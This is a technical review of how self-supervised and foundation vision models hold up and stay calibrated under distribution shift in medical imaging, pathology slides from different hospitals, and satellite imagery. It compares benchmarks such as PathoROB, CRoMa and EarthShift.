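Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, found self-supervised networks more robust than supervised ones. They pre-trained networks on jigsaw puzzles and fine-tuned them for two tasks, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and outlining 20 organs and other structures in CT scans. The baselines had the same design and the same few labels but started from scratch. To score an outline, they used the Dice score,

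$$\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $A$ is the predicted area and $B$ the correct one. A perfect match scores 1.

On undamaged images, self-supervised pre-training raised accuracy on X-rays from 73.9% to 76.1% and the Dice score on CT from 0.900 to 0.910. Navarro and colleagues then damaged the test images with noise, blur, lower resolution and changes of brightness and contrast. The self-supervised network did better under all seven corruptions on X-rays and under six on CT. Both CT networks failed under the seventh, impulse noise, with Dice scores of about 0.1.

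The most striking result came from a separate collection of kidney scans that neither network had trained on, where the self-supervised network scored 0.670 and the baseline 0.486. However, the baseline had learned from only 8 CT scans, while the self-supervised network had seen 913 more during its jigsaw training. The researchers credit part of the gain to these extra scans. The result shows how useful unlabelled scans can be, but not how much of the gain came from the jigsaw task and how much from the larger, more varied collection.

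Fedorov, Geenjaar and colleagues (2021), in *Tasting the Cake*, reached a much less favourable conclusion for brain MRI. Their contrastive methods learned to match two scans of each person, one showing the brain's anatomy and the other summarising its activity at rest. They then froze the encoders, trained a linear classifier to separate healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease, and tested it on distorted scans.

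On the anatomical scans, the supervised network usually did better than the self-supervised ones, and adding dropout during training made it more robust still. But on the activity scans, two of the self-supervised methods beat the supervised network in most tests, and dropout didn't help. The paper's main finding, that a supervised network with dropout can perform best, therefore applies only to the anatomical scans.

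Fedorov and colleagues also write in the abstract that extensive augmentation can counter the self-supervised methods' weakness. They added noise to one method's pre-training scans with a probability of one third. This partly helped on anatomical scans, may have made some other distortions harder to handle, and didn't work on activity scans.

It isn't always clear which distortions a medical network should be robust to. Enlarging a scan 1.7 times, for example, left only the centre of the brain in view. A network could still do well by using the size of the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces whose size is a known sign of Alzheimer's disease, but that wouldn't make it better on whole scans.

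| | Navarro and colleagues | Fedorov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | chest X-rays and CT | brain MRI |
| Task | detect pneumonia, outline organs | recognise Alzheimer's disease |
| Self-supervised task | jigsaw puzzles | match two scans of one person |
| After pre-training | fine-tuning | frozen encoder, linear classifier |
| Supervised baseline | few labels and far fewer images | same dataset, with and without dropout |

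The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but their baselines probably explain much of the disagreement. Navarro's group gave the self-supervised networks many extra images, while Fedorov's group used the same dataset for both kinds of network and strengthened the supervised one with dropout. The 2024 benchmark is consistent with this explanation, since self-supervision did best on the datasets with the fewest labelled images.

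### DINOv3 on chest X-rays

Larger images matter in medicine because a finding may cover only a few pixels. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks on seven collections totaling more than 814,000 X-rays in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*. They compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with supervised training on ImageNet, using a transformer (ViT-B) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B). The table shows mean AUROC, in percent, over the six adult collections.

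| Network and pre-training | 224 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| ViT-B, DINOv3 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, supervised | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, DINOv3 | 84.4 | 86.0 |

Larger images doubled DINOv3's lead over supervised pre-training from 0.8 to 1.6 points with the transformer. The lead hardly changed with the convolutional network (0.5 and 0.7 points), because the supervised version gained almost as much. The claim that DINOv3 needs high resolution to show its advantage therefore rests mainly on the transformer results. Larger images helped most with small or sharply bounded findings, such as lung nodules. Increasing the size further to 1,024 pixels significantly improved results in only 2 of 15 comparisons and made training several times slower. On X-rays of children, neither the pre-training nor the image size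 made a clear difference.

In a test closer to what a hospital would face, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them, without retraining, on two other American collections. At 512 pixels, AUROC fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points. DINOv3 did better on the Boston X-rays and scored highest on both outside collections, but its scores didn't consistently fall less than the others'. With the transformer, they fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 and 2.3 for supervised pre-training.

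Wrong training labels hurt DINOv3 more than supervised pre-training. On one collection, the researchers deleted up to 40% of the positive labels for abnormal findings and added false ones at a quarter of that rate. The transformer's AUROC fell from 90.3 to 77.9 with DINOv3 and from 86.4 to 80.7 with supervised pre-training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that rotation prediction made networks more resistant to wrong labels, but this benefit doesn't extend to every self-supervised method.

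With its weights frozen and a small trained classifier on top, the largest DINOv3 network averaged 82.3 on the adult collections at 512 pixels, below every fine-tuned network in the table. DINOv3's strong results with a frozen encoder on everyday photographs therefore don't carry over to X-rays.

The study covers calibration in much less detail. Its supplement plots calibration curves for different image sizes, but the main results rank networks by AUROC. The training loss also gives rare findings extra weight, which can inflate the predicted probabilities. If a finding appears in 2% of X-rays and the weights make positive and negative cases count equally in total, a network that learned nothing about the finding would give every patient a probability of 50%. Its AUROC would correctly be 0.5, but its probability would be 25 times too high. A network that recognises the finding can have a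 good AUROC and still overstate the risk, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the probabilities on its own patients before using them.

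## Tissue slides from different hospitals: the robustness index and PathoROB

Before anyone can look for cancer in a tissue sample, a laboratory has to slice the tissue and stain it with dyes, and for computer analysis it also has to scan the slide. Laboratories process tissue differently and use different staining reagents and scanners. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) describes how these choices change the images even when the disease is the same. For example, one hospital's slides may be more purple than another's.

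Pathology foundation models are large encoders trained on small square tiles cut from such slides. Most use DINOv2's training method, which matches different crops of the same tile. These crops share traces of the laboratory and scanner. Unless the augmentations remove these traces, training can make a network encode the hospital as well as the tissue. Van Assel and colleagues make a similar argument about fog.

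This does most harm when the hospital correlates with the diagnosis. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) gives the example of one institution that contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. A classifier can then rely on the institution, as Shi and colleagues' classifiers relied on the digit beside a vehicle.

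### The index of January 2025

To measure how strongly hospitals shape a network's embeddings, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. A program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image, then divides the number that share the image's tissue class by the number that share its hospital. If $t_i$ of the neighbours of image $i$ share its tissue class and $h_i$ share its hospital, the index is

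$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i t_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

where both sums run over all the images. De Jong's group used 50 neighbours, while *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25. Suppose the 25 nearest neighbours of one image are these:

| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same tissue | 12 | 3 |
| Other tissue | 8 | 2 |

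Fifteen neighbours share the image's tissue and 20 share its hospital, so this image alone would give an index of 15/20, or 0.75. Twelve neighbours share both, so they count in both the numerator and the denominator.

The test images were 2,000 tiles from five medical centres, covering five cancer types, each from a different organ. Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h each scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Random embeddings would also score about 1, because two tiles picked at random from this collection share a cancer type as often as they share a centre.

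The index measures whether tissue or hospital has more influence on the distances between embeddings, but embeddings can still encode the hospital when tissue has more influence. A linear classifier identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy from the embeddings of every foundation model, including Virchow2. Its accuracy for cancer type was only 69% to 83%.

De Jong and colleagues also traced wrong answers back to the hospital. They took the breast and colon cancer images that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong and looked at the neighbours whose labels had produced the wrong answer. Only these two cancer types had images from all five hospitals. If the hospital had no influence, one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the same hospital as the image. The share was higher for every model, and above 95% for Phikon-v2's closest neighbours. A linear classifier was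 also more likely to get the affected images wrong, so a trained classifier does not simply learn to ignore the hospital.

### PathoROB and its changed scale

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, turned the idea into a public benchmark, PathoROB, and tested 20 models on 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. The images come from three collections:

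- Camelyon contains lymph-node tissue with and without breast-cancer metastases.
- TCGA, a public cancer archive, supplies several cancer types.
- Tolkach-ESCA contains different kinds of tissue from the oesophagus.

The paper's abstract counts four datasets, presumably because the benchmark uses TCGA in two versions.

PathoROB's index has the same name as the earlier one but a different formula. It ignores neighbours that share both tissue and hospital, or neither, because their closeness could come from either signal. It also excludes tiles from the same slide. Let $a_i$ be the number of neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital, and $b_i$ the number with other tissue from the same hospital. The index is

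$$\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i (a_i + b_i)}$$

and runs from 0 to 1. In the example above, it is 3/(3 + 8), or 0.27, compared with 0.75 under the January formula.

On the same neighbours, the January index is above 1 exactly when PathoROB's is above 0.5, because neighbours that share both tissue and hospital add equally to the numerator and denominator of the January ratio. But the two studies used different images and neighbourhood sizes, so their published scores can't be compared this way. UNI2-h scored 0.93 in January, below the balance point of 1, and 0.757 in PathoROB, well above the balance point of 0.5, but this doesn't mean that the network improved.

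*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models' average scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, with large differences between datasets. The table shows figures for seven networks, computed with PathoROB's method in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of training slides come from Grisi and colleagues.

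| Network | Training slides | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophagus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.858 | 0.478 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 0.623 | 0.011 | 0.795 | 0.476 |
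| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

On Camelyon, nearly all of Phikon's informative neighbours came from the same hospital and showed the wrong tissue. A developer who looked only at the oesophagus results would have missed this.

Ebbert and Della Corte also cite a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness in PathoROB. *HERO* (2026), which presents another pathology model, found that the index rose with the number of training slides across six public models. The table shows that the relationship is loose. Midnight-12k matched UNI2-h despite training on a small fraction as many slides, and Phikon-v2 did no better than Phikon despite training on nearly ten times as many. In Grisi and colleagues' tests, the ordinary DINOv2 network, trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.561 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of 20 pathology networks, but it was slightly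 worse than all of them at separating tumour from normal tissue.

### Classifiers trained on biased data

PathoROB also tests how a classifier performs when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in its training data. A researcher trains a linear probe on frozen embeddings several times, strengthening the correlation each time. In the first training set, tumour and normal tiles are equally common at each hospital. In the last set of a two-hospital test, one hospital supplies only tumour tiles and the other only normal ones. The number of tiles and the overall shares of each class and hospital stay fixed. Hospital and diagnosis are uncorrelated in the test images, so any loss of accuracy shows how far the probe relied on the hospital.

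If $a(V_0)$ is the accuracy with no link and $a(V_s)$ the accuracy at each of $S$ stronger links, the average performance drop is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\frac{a(V_s)}{a(V_0)} - 1\right)$$

Grisi and colleagues object that this gives failures of different severity the same score. With two classes, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% and one from 95% to 79.2% both count as a drop of 16.7%, even though the first classifier has fallen to chance and the second has lost only about a third of its advantage over chance. They therefore divide the loss in accuracy by the classifier's initial advantage over chance.

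By that corrected measure, a higher PathoROB index was associated with a smaller loss across 20 networks, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 on hospitals in the training data. This makes the index useful for choosing a network before training a classifier, at least when hospital and diagnosis are likely to coincide. Kömen and colleagues conclude that less robust networks can cause major diagnostic errors.

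These comparisons rank pathology networks, but none includes a supervised baseline, so they don't show whether networks trained with labels would store less information about the hospital.

### A margin for every image

The PathoROB index leaves out a tile if none of its nearest neighbours is informative. Grisi and colleagues found that on Camelyon, where PathoROB's procedure selects 11 neighbours, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to the score, depending on the network. A tile's nearest neighbours usually share both its tissue and its hospital, which makes them uninformative, and the first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest. Two networks' scores can therefore be based on different sets of tiles.

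Their alternative, the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), searches outwards from each image until it has found five informative neighbours of each type. Let $d_{\text{tissue}}$ be the average distance to the five nearest images of the same tissue from other hospitals, and $d_{\text{hospital}}$ the average distance to the five nearest images of other tissue from the same hospital. Then

$$\mathrm{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{\text{hospital}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{hospital}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

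which lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the tissue matters more. With distances of 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 of the 20 networks had a positive median. Hibou-L was trained on more than a million slides, which again shows that a large archive is not enough to make a network robust. CONCH, which was trained partly on image captions, and its successor were among the five best networks on all three datasets. Captions may help because they describe the tissue but rarely the stain. However, MUSK was also trained on captions and had a median of only 0.04 on Camelyon, so the evidence that captions help is weak.

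Model rankings by median CRoMa agreed closely across the three datasets, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which came seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two. It was trained only on TCGA images, which may partly explain its first place on TCGA but not on the oesophagus dataset.

CRoMa adds little to the older index for choosing between networks, because the two produce similar rankings (correlations of 0.93 to 0.95). On Camelyon, simply measuring how well a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital gave almost the same order (a correlation of −0.94).

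CRoMa is more informative about individual images. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, but the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of tiles with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. The least robust tenth of tiles had a negative average margin for every network on every dataset. A developer could check whether such tiles come mainly from one hospital or one kind of tumour, although Grisi and colleagues have not demonstrated this use. CRoMa can only detect the effect of a known confounding factor, such as the scanner, if each image is labelled for that factor.

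### Nine slides from one hospital

Differences between slides can be a problem even within one hospital. PANDA-PLUS-Bench contains 2,770 tiles from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same Dutch hospital. The classifier has to recognise healthy tissue and the Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. Whether the tissue shows pattern 3 or 4 affects whether a patient is monitored or treated.

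Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Accuracy was between 71.5% and 79.6% when training and test tiles came from the same slide, but between 47.2% and 59.7% when the test slide was new. Based on the published tile counts, always predicting "pattern 4" would give an average accuracy of about 46% on new slides, and four of the seven networks did hardly better. Some of the drop may reflect real differences between patients, and nine slides are too few to rank the networks reliably.

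HistoEncoder, trained specifically on prostate tissue, was the most accurate on new slides, but its embeddings also made it easiest to tell which slide a tile came from (90.3% accuracy, where chance is 11.1%). Virchow2, which had stood out for its robustness in January 2025, scored only 47.2% on new slides. A network that stores less about the source is therefore not always better, because it may also store less about the tissue that matters.

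### How far repairs go

Developers can try to remove the hospital's influence from the images or from the embeddings. Stain normalisation recolours each slide to match a reference slide. Batch correction adjusts the embeddings, for instance by subtracting each hospital's average. In PathoROB, these methods considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. Ebbert and Della Corte report that combining the two still left some loss of accuracy between hospitals.

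Batch correction can also remove real information. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, regardless of the hospital. If 80% of tiles from hospital A and 20% from hospital B show tumour, the hospital averages are 0.8 and 0.2. After each hospital's average is subtracted, a tumour tile has a value of 0.2 at hospital A and 0.8 at hospital B. The correction creates this difference between hospitals because it treats a difference between patients as a technical one. For this reason, De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can remove the hospital's influence afterwards without bias.

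*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology encoders without labels to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. The paper's main text does not describe the training loss, but the company released two of the fine-tuned networks. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and it rose for every network. The fine-tuned networks had not trained on images from any of the hospitals in Camelyon, so the gain carried over to new hospitals. Among the networks that were not already good on Camelyon, Phikon had the smallest absolute gain, reaching only 0.244.

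The table gives results before and after fine-tuning for six of the ten. Gene expression is the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity.

| Network | PathoROB index | Gene expression | Linear-probe score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 0.375 → 0.394 | 79.3 → 80.7 | 4.5 → 3.0 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 → 0.885 | 0.388 → 0.410 | 82.4 → 83.0 | 3.4 → 3.2 |
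| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.908 | 0.414 → 0.429 | 86.3 → 85.5 | 3.7 → 2.5 |
| H0-mini | 0.814 → 0.868 | 0.396 → 0.408 | 83.5 → 82.4 | 3.0 → 3.7 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 0.403 → 0.414 | 84.8 → 85.1 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.886 → 0.918 | 0.420 → 0.418 | 85.1 → 85.3 | 3.7 → 4.0 |

Filiot and colleagues report "no observed trade-off" between robustness and performance, which holds on average. All ten networks scored higher on a set of 63 whole-slide tasks, with the mean rising from 54.9 to 56.6, and nine improved at predicting gene expression. Results on THUNDER, a benchmark of tile-level tasks, are more mixed. Eight networks improved their combined rank, but that rank includes a test of resistance to adversarial attacks, on which all ten improved. Without that test, six improved, one stayed level and three got worse.

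The paper also argues that correcting the embeddings alone is not enough. In one test, a network had to find the same piece of tissue in images from other scanners. Fine-tuning raised the average precision of one network, H-Optimus-0, from 0.91 to about 0.99, and good matches appeared roughly eight layers earlier. This shows that fine-tuning changed much of the network, but the test did not include embeddings with a simple correction, so we can't tell from it how much worse the simple correction would be.

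Other training methods give smaller or less certain gains. A short extra training stage raised *HERO*'s robustness index from 0.881 to 0.892 and lowered its gene-expression score from 0.414 to 0.404. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on with strongly altered images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features.

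### Robust features and calibrated confidence

The robustness index and CRoMa describe distances between embeddings, and the biased-probe test measures accuracy, so none of them measures whether a classifier's confidence is right. Filiot and colleagues report calibration as one of THUNDER's tasks. After fine-tuning, calibration error fell for five of the ten networks and rose for the other five, although the robustness index rose for all ten. Virchow2 and GenBio-PathFM, the two most robust networks before fine-tuning, became less well calibrated.

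The calibration scores are averages over THUNDER's datasets, with no separate scores for hospitals missing from a classifier's training data, so they don't show how well calibrated a classifier is at a new hospital.

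## Satellite images: calibration of pre-trained models under real shifts

Satellite images vary with the place, season, weather and sensor. Geospatial foundation models are large encoders pre-trained on unlabelled satellite images and then adapted to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) searched 152 papers on these models and found none that reported ECE or any other calibration score.

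The calibration of 16 encoders has been measured on ordinary images and on images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. The EarthShift benchmark, the best evidence on real shifts, covers accuracy but not calibration.

### Sixteen encoders and one kind of classifier

Eight of the encoders learned from satellite or aerial images without labels. Panopticon and DINOv3-Sat used self-distillation, and the other six mainly learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. DOFA also learned to match features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, so labels may have influenced it indirectly. Seven encoders learned from everyday photographs, six of them with labels. The remaining encoder applies random filters and has no pre-training.

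Lehmann and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on four classification datasets with between 10 and 45 classes. They chose the strength of the penalty on large weights based on accuracy rather than calibration. They set aside 400 validation images for temperature scaling and added the rest to the training set. They did not use altered images for either the probe or the temperature scaling.

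Each alteration has five strengths. The simulated clouds cover about 20% of the pixels at the lowest strength and the whole image at the highest. The table gives averages over the four datasets, and its last three columns show ECE at the middle strength.

| Encoder | Pre-training | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | ECE, cloud | ECE, noise | ECE, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panopticon | satellite, no labels | 88.1% | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
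| DINOv3-Sat | satellite, no labels | 87.7% | 0.025 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| TerraMind | satellite, no labels | 86.9% | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| DOFA | satellite, no labels | 86.7% | 0.039 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Clay | satellite, no labels | 84.9% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| OlmoEarth base | satellite, no labels | 83.7% | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Prithvi | satellite, no labels | 82.5% | 0.062 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
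| OlmoEarth tiny | satellite, no labels | 77.5% | 0.026 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-L DINOv3 | photographs, no labels | 85.4% | 0.048 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| ViT-L | photographs, labels | 87.0% | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| MobileNetV3 | photographs, labels | 83.7% | 0.044 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| ViT-B | photographs, labels | 83.5% | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Swin-Tiny | photographs, labels | 83.5% | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
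| ResNet-50 | photographs, labels | 82.9% | 0.030 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-18 | photographs, labels | 81.0% | 0.039 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Random filters | none | 73.9% | 0.039 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.17 |

### Accuracy and calibration before and after the shift

On ordinary images, the most accurate encoders were usually well calibrated, but there were exceptions. OlmoEarth tiny was the least accurate of the pre-trained encoders, yet its ECE was about as low as that of Panopticon, the most accurate. The random filters had nearly the same ECE as the average pre-trained encoder but were about ten points less accurate.

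The ECE ranking on ordinary images said almost nothing about the ranking under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ pairs of encoders keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Ranking the 16 encoders by ECE on ordinary images and at the middle cloud strength gave orders that barely agreed ($\tau$ = 0.07). Of the 120 pairs of encoders, about 64 kept their order and 56 swapped. Accuracy on ordinary images predicted the ECE ranking under cloud somewhat better ($\tau$ = 0.27). These values are imprecise with only 16 encoders, but for all three alterations, the agreement weakened as the alteration got stronger.

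Average accuracy fell from 84% to 66% under blur, 34% under cloud and 15% under noise, all at the middle strength. ECE rose in the same order, and nearly all the classifiers were overconfident. At 15% accuracy most classifiers are close to chance, so ECE under noise mainly measures how confident they remain on images they can no longer classify. The blur results are more useful for comparing encoders. Under blur, the satellite encoders had an average ECE of 0.17 and the photograph encoders 0.07.

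The satellite encoders had a higher average ECE than the photograph encoders in all 15 combinations of alteration and strength. Lehmann and colleagues link this to the type of pre-training image, but the two groups also differ in their use of labels. All eight satellite encoders learned without labels, while six of the seven photograph encoders learned with them. Only ConvNeXt-L DINOv3, which learned from photographs without labels, can help separate the two explanations. Its ECE was close to the average of the six encoders trained with labels under cloud and blur, and well below it under noise. This suggests that the lack of labels is not the main cause, although one network is weak evidence.

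The groups also differ in architecture, size and augmentation. Satellite encoders that learn by reconstruction mostly train without the blurring and recolouring common in pre-training on photographs, and this difference may explain part of the gap.

Lehmann and colleagues also propose a mechanism. If an alteration hardly moves the embeddings, the linear probe gets no signal to lower its confidence, even when the alteration has destroyed the information it needs. They compared how each encoder arranges its embeddings before and after an alteration, using a similarity score that is 1 when the arrangement stays the same. The satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the photograph encoders about 0.61. The evidence is only a correlation, and Panopticon doesn't fit the pattern well. Its embeddings moved little (0.79), but it made the fewest highly confident mistakes among the images whose embeddings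 had moved most.

### Why temperature scaling recovered almost nothing

Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a number $T$, needs labelled images to fit that number. Lehmann and colleagues chose the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the 400 images they had set aside:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{400}\log \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T}\right)_{y_i}$$

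Here $z_i$ holds the raw outputs for image $i$, softmax turns them into probabilities, and $y_i$ is the true label.

Suppose a two-class classifier's raw output is always 4 higher for the class it chooses than for the other. Its confidence is then 0.98. If it is right on 88% of ordinary images, the best temperature is about 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.88 and the ECE to 0. Then suppose clouds reduce its accuracy to 60% while its raw outputs stay the same. The rescaled confidence is still 0.88, so the ECE is 0.28. A temperature of about 10 would correct this, but it can't be estimated from the ordinary images.

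The study's results were much like this example. Temperature scaling improved calibration on ordinary images, but at the middle cloud strength it slightly raised the average ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph encoders. This agrees with the image results of Ovadia and colleagues.

Prithvi's ECE fell by 0.066, while Swin-Tiny's rose by 0.069. Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident on ordinary images, as ConvNeXt was in tests by Hekler and colleagues. That would explain both the rise and why Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE under cloud before scaling.

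Averaging five linear probes helped a little more, lowering ECE under cloud by about 0.02 on average, according to the published figures for each encoder. All five probes used the same frozen encoder, so this did not test full ensembles. They also used a different training algorithm from the original probe, which may account for some of the gain.

A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible classifiers instead of using one, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on ordinary images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A developer would have to expect a lot of cloud for this classifier to be worthwhile.

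Sending uncertain images to a person didn't solve the problem either. Under severe cloud, leaving out the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence hardly raised the accuracy of the rest, because so many wrong predictions had high confidence.

### Confidence for every pixel of a map

A mapping model assigns each pixel a class, such as "building" or "background". Pixel-level ECE applies the usual ECE formula, counting each pixel as one prediction. Because common classes make up most of the pixels, the score can be low even when the model is poorly calibrated on rare classes.

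Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels. The model labels 9,500 of them as background with confidence 0.99 and is right on 99% of these. It labels the other 500 as building with confidence 0.90 and is right on half. The pixel-level ECE is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, which looks excellent even though the model is far too confident in its building labels.

Lehmann and colleagues trained a small decoder on each of 15 frozen encoders (all but the random filters) for five mapping datasets. They tested only noise and blur, leaving out clouds because one dataset already has real clouds as a class to be mapped. From ordinary images to the strongest blur, pixel-level ECE grew 4.75-fold on average for the satellite encoders and 3.47-fold for the photograph encoders. Under noise, it grew 8.3-fold and 7.3-fold, respectively. The ranking of encoders by ECE again changed almost completely by the middle strength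 of noise ($\tau$ of about 0.05). They did not try temperature scaling on maps.

### EarthShift and REOBench

*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tests real shifts by pairing datasets for the same task. One dataset in each pair represents the conditions a model was trained for, and the other differs, for example in place, time period, sensor, scale or source. The benchmark has 11 tasks and five types of shift.

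The eight geospatial models did about 20% worse on the shifted data, regardless of architecture, size, pre-training or fine-tuning method. General image models and fully supervised ones were about as robust as the geospatial models, so pre-training on satellite images did not clearly improve robustness. No model was best on every type of shift, and after full fine-tuning each of the top three came first on one or two types. For a developer who expects a new sensor, the sensor results are therefore more useful than the overall average.

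Other benchmarks have produced similar results. In *GeoCrossBench*, which tests models on images from satellites that record different bands of light, the best existing remote-sensing models did not beat the general-purpose DINOv3. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) found that pre-training tended to help when labelled data were scarce, but that models still generalised poorly to new places.

Real shifts make it hard to find the cause of a failure because, as *RSPDBench* (2026) points out, shifts like EarthShift's usually change several things at once. A model may fail in another country because of differences in the crops, the light or the way local experts drew the labels. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial corruptions, which change one thing at a time. It applies 12 corruptions, including haze, missing strips of data, rotation and compression, to high-resolution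 images at five strengths and tests models on six tasks. Like EarthShift, REOBench reports no calibration scores.

The table shows four of the models. Scene classification is measured by accuracy. Land-cover mapping is measured by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages the results over classes.

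| Model | Pre-training | Scenes, clean → corrupted | Mapping, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatMAE++ | masked reconstruction | 91.4 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 54.0 |
| Scale-MAE | masked reconstruction | 75.8 → 50.3 | 68.9 → 60.0 |
| RemoteCLIP, ViT-L | images with text | 95.5 → 90.3 | 56.7 → 50.3 |
| GeoRSCLIP, ViT-L | images with text | 97.4 → 91.8 | 56.8 → 49.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that contrastive models are more robust than masked ones. The difference is large for scene classification. In mapping, the contrastive models lost slightly less accuracy when images were corrupted, but they were still less accurate than the masked models on those images. The contrastive models also learned from text written about the images, so the result doesn't show that a label-free method such as SimCLR would beat masked reconstruction.

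Motion blur was the most harmful corruption for 15 of the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested on scene classification, but it was the mildest of the three alterations in the calibration study. How harmful a corruption is depends on the images and the set-up, so developers should test it on images like their own.

### What a frozen encoder shows about a fine-tuned one

Results from a frozen encoder with a linear probe are directly relevant to developers who plan to keep the encoder frozen, as many do to save computing time. The choice of classifier still matters, though. In *geo-eval-harness*, a separate study of 100 models, Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026) found that switching from a nearest-neighbour classifier to a linear probe raised scores by 15.3 points on average and changed the ranking considerably ($\tau$ = 0.60).

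Whether frozen results predict accuracy after fine-tuning depends on the task. Pant (2026), in *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation*, trained Prithvi and TerraMind to find farm fields in six countries, once with a frozen encoder and once with full fine-tuning. Both versions used the same decoder, so any gain from fine-tuning could not come from a stronger decoder. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and country, the two versions differed by less than 0.02 in AUROC. The main exception was Kenya, where Prithvi scored 0.653 when frozen and 0.771 when fine-tuned. Only about 0.1% of the pixels in the Kenyan images belonged to fields, so the decoder had few examples to learn from.

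Pant also trained models in one country and tested them in another. With Kenya left out, the frozen versions of the pre-trained models did better on average than the fine-tuned ones, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy under shift. But Pant left out Kenya after seeing the data, so this result is exploratory. Over all 30 transfers between countries, a U-Net (a standard mapping network) trained from scratch on labelled data beat both pre-trained models.

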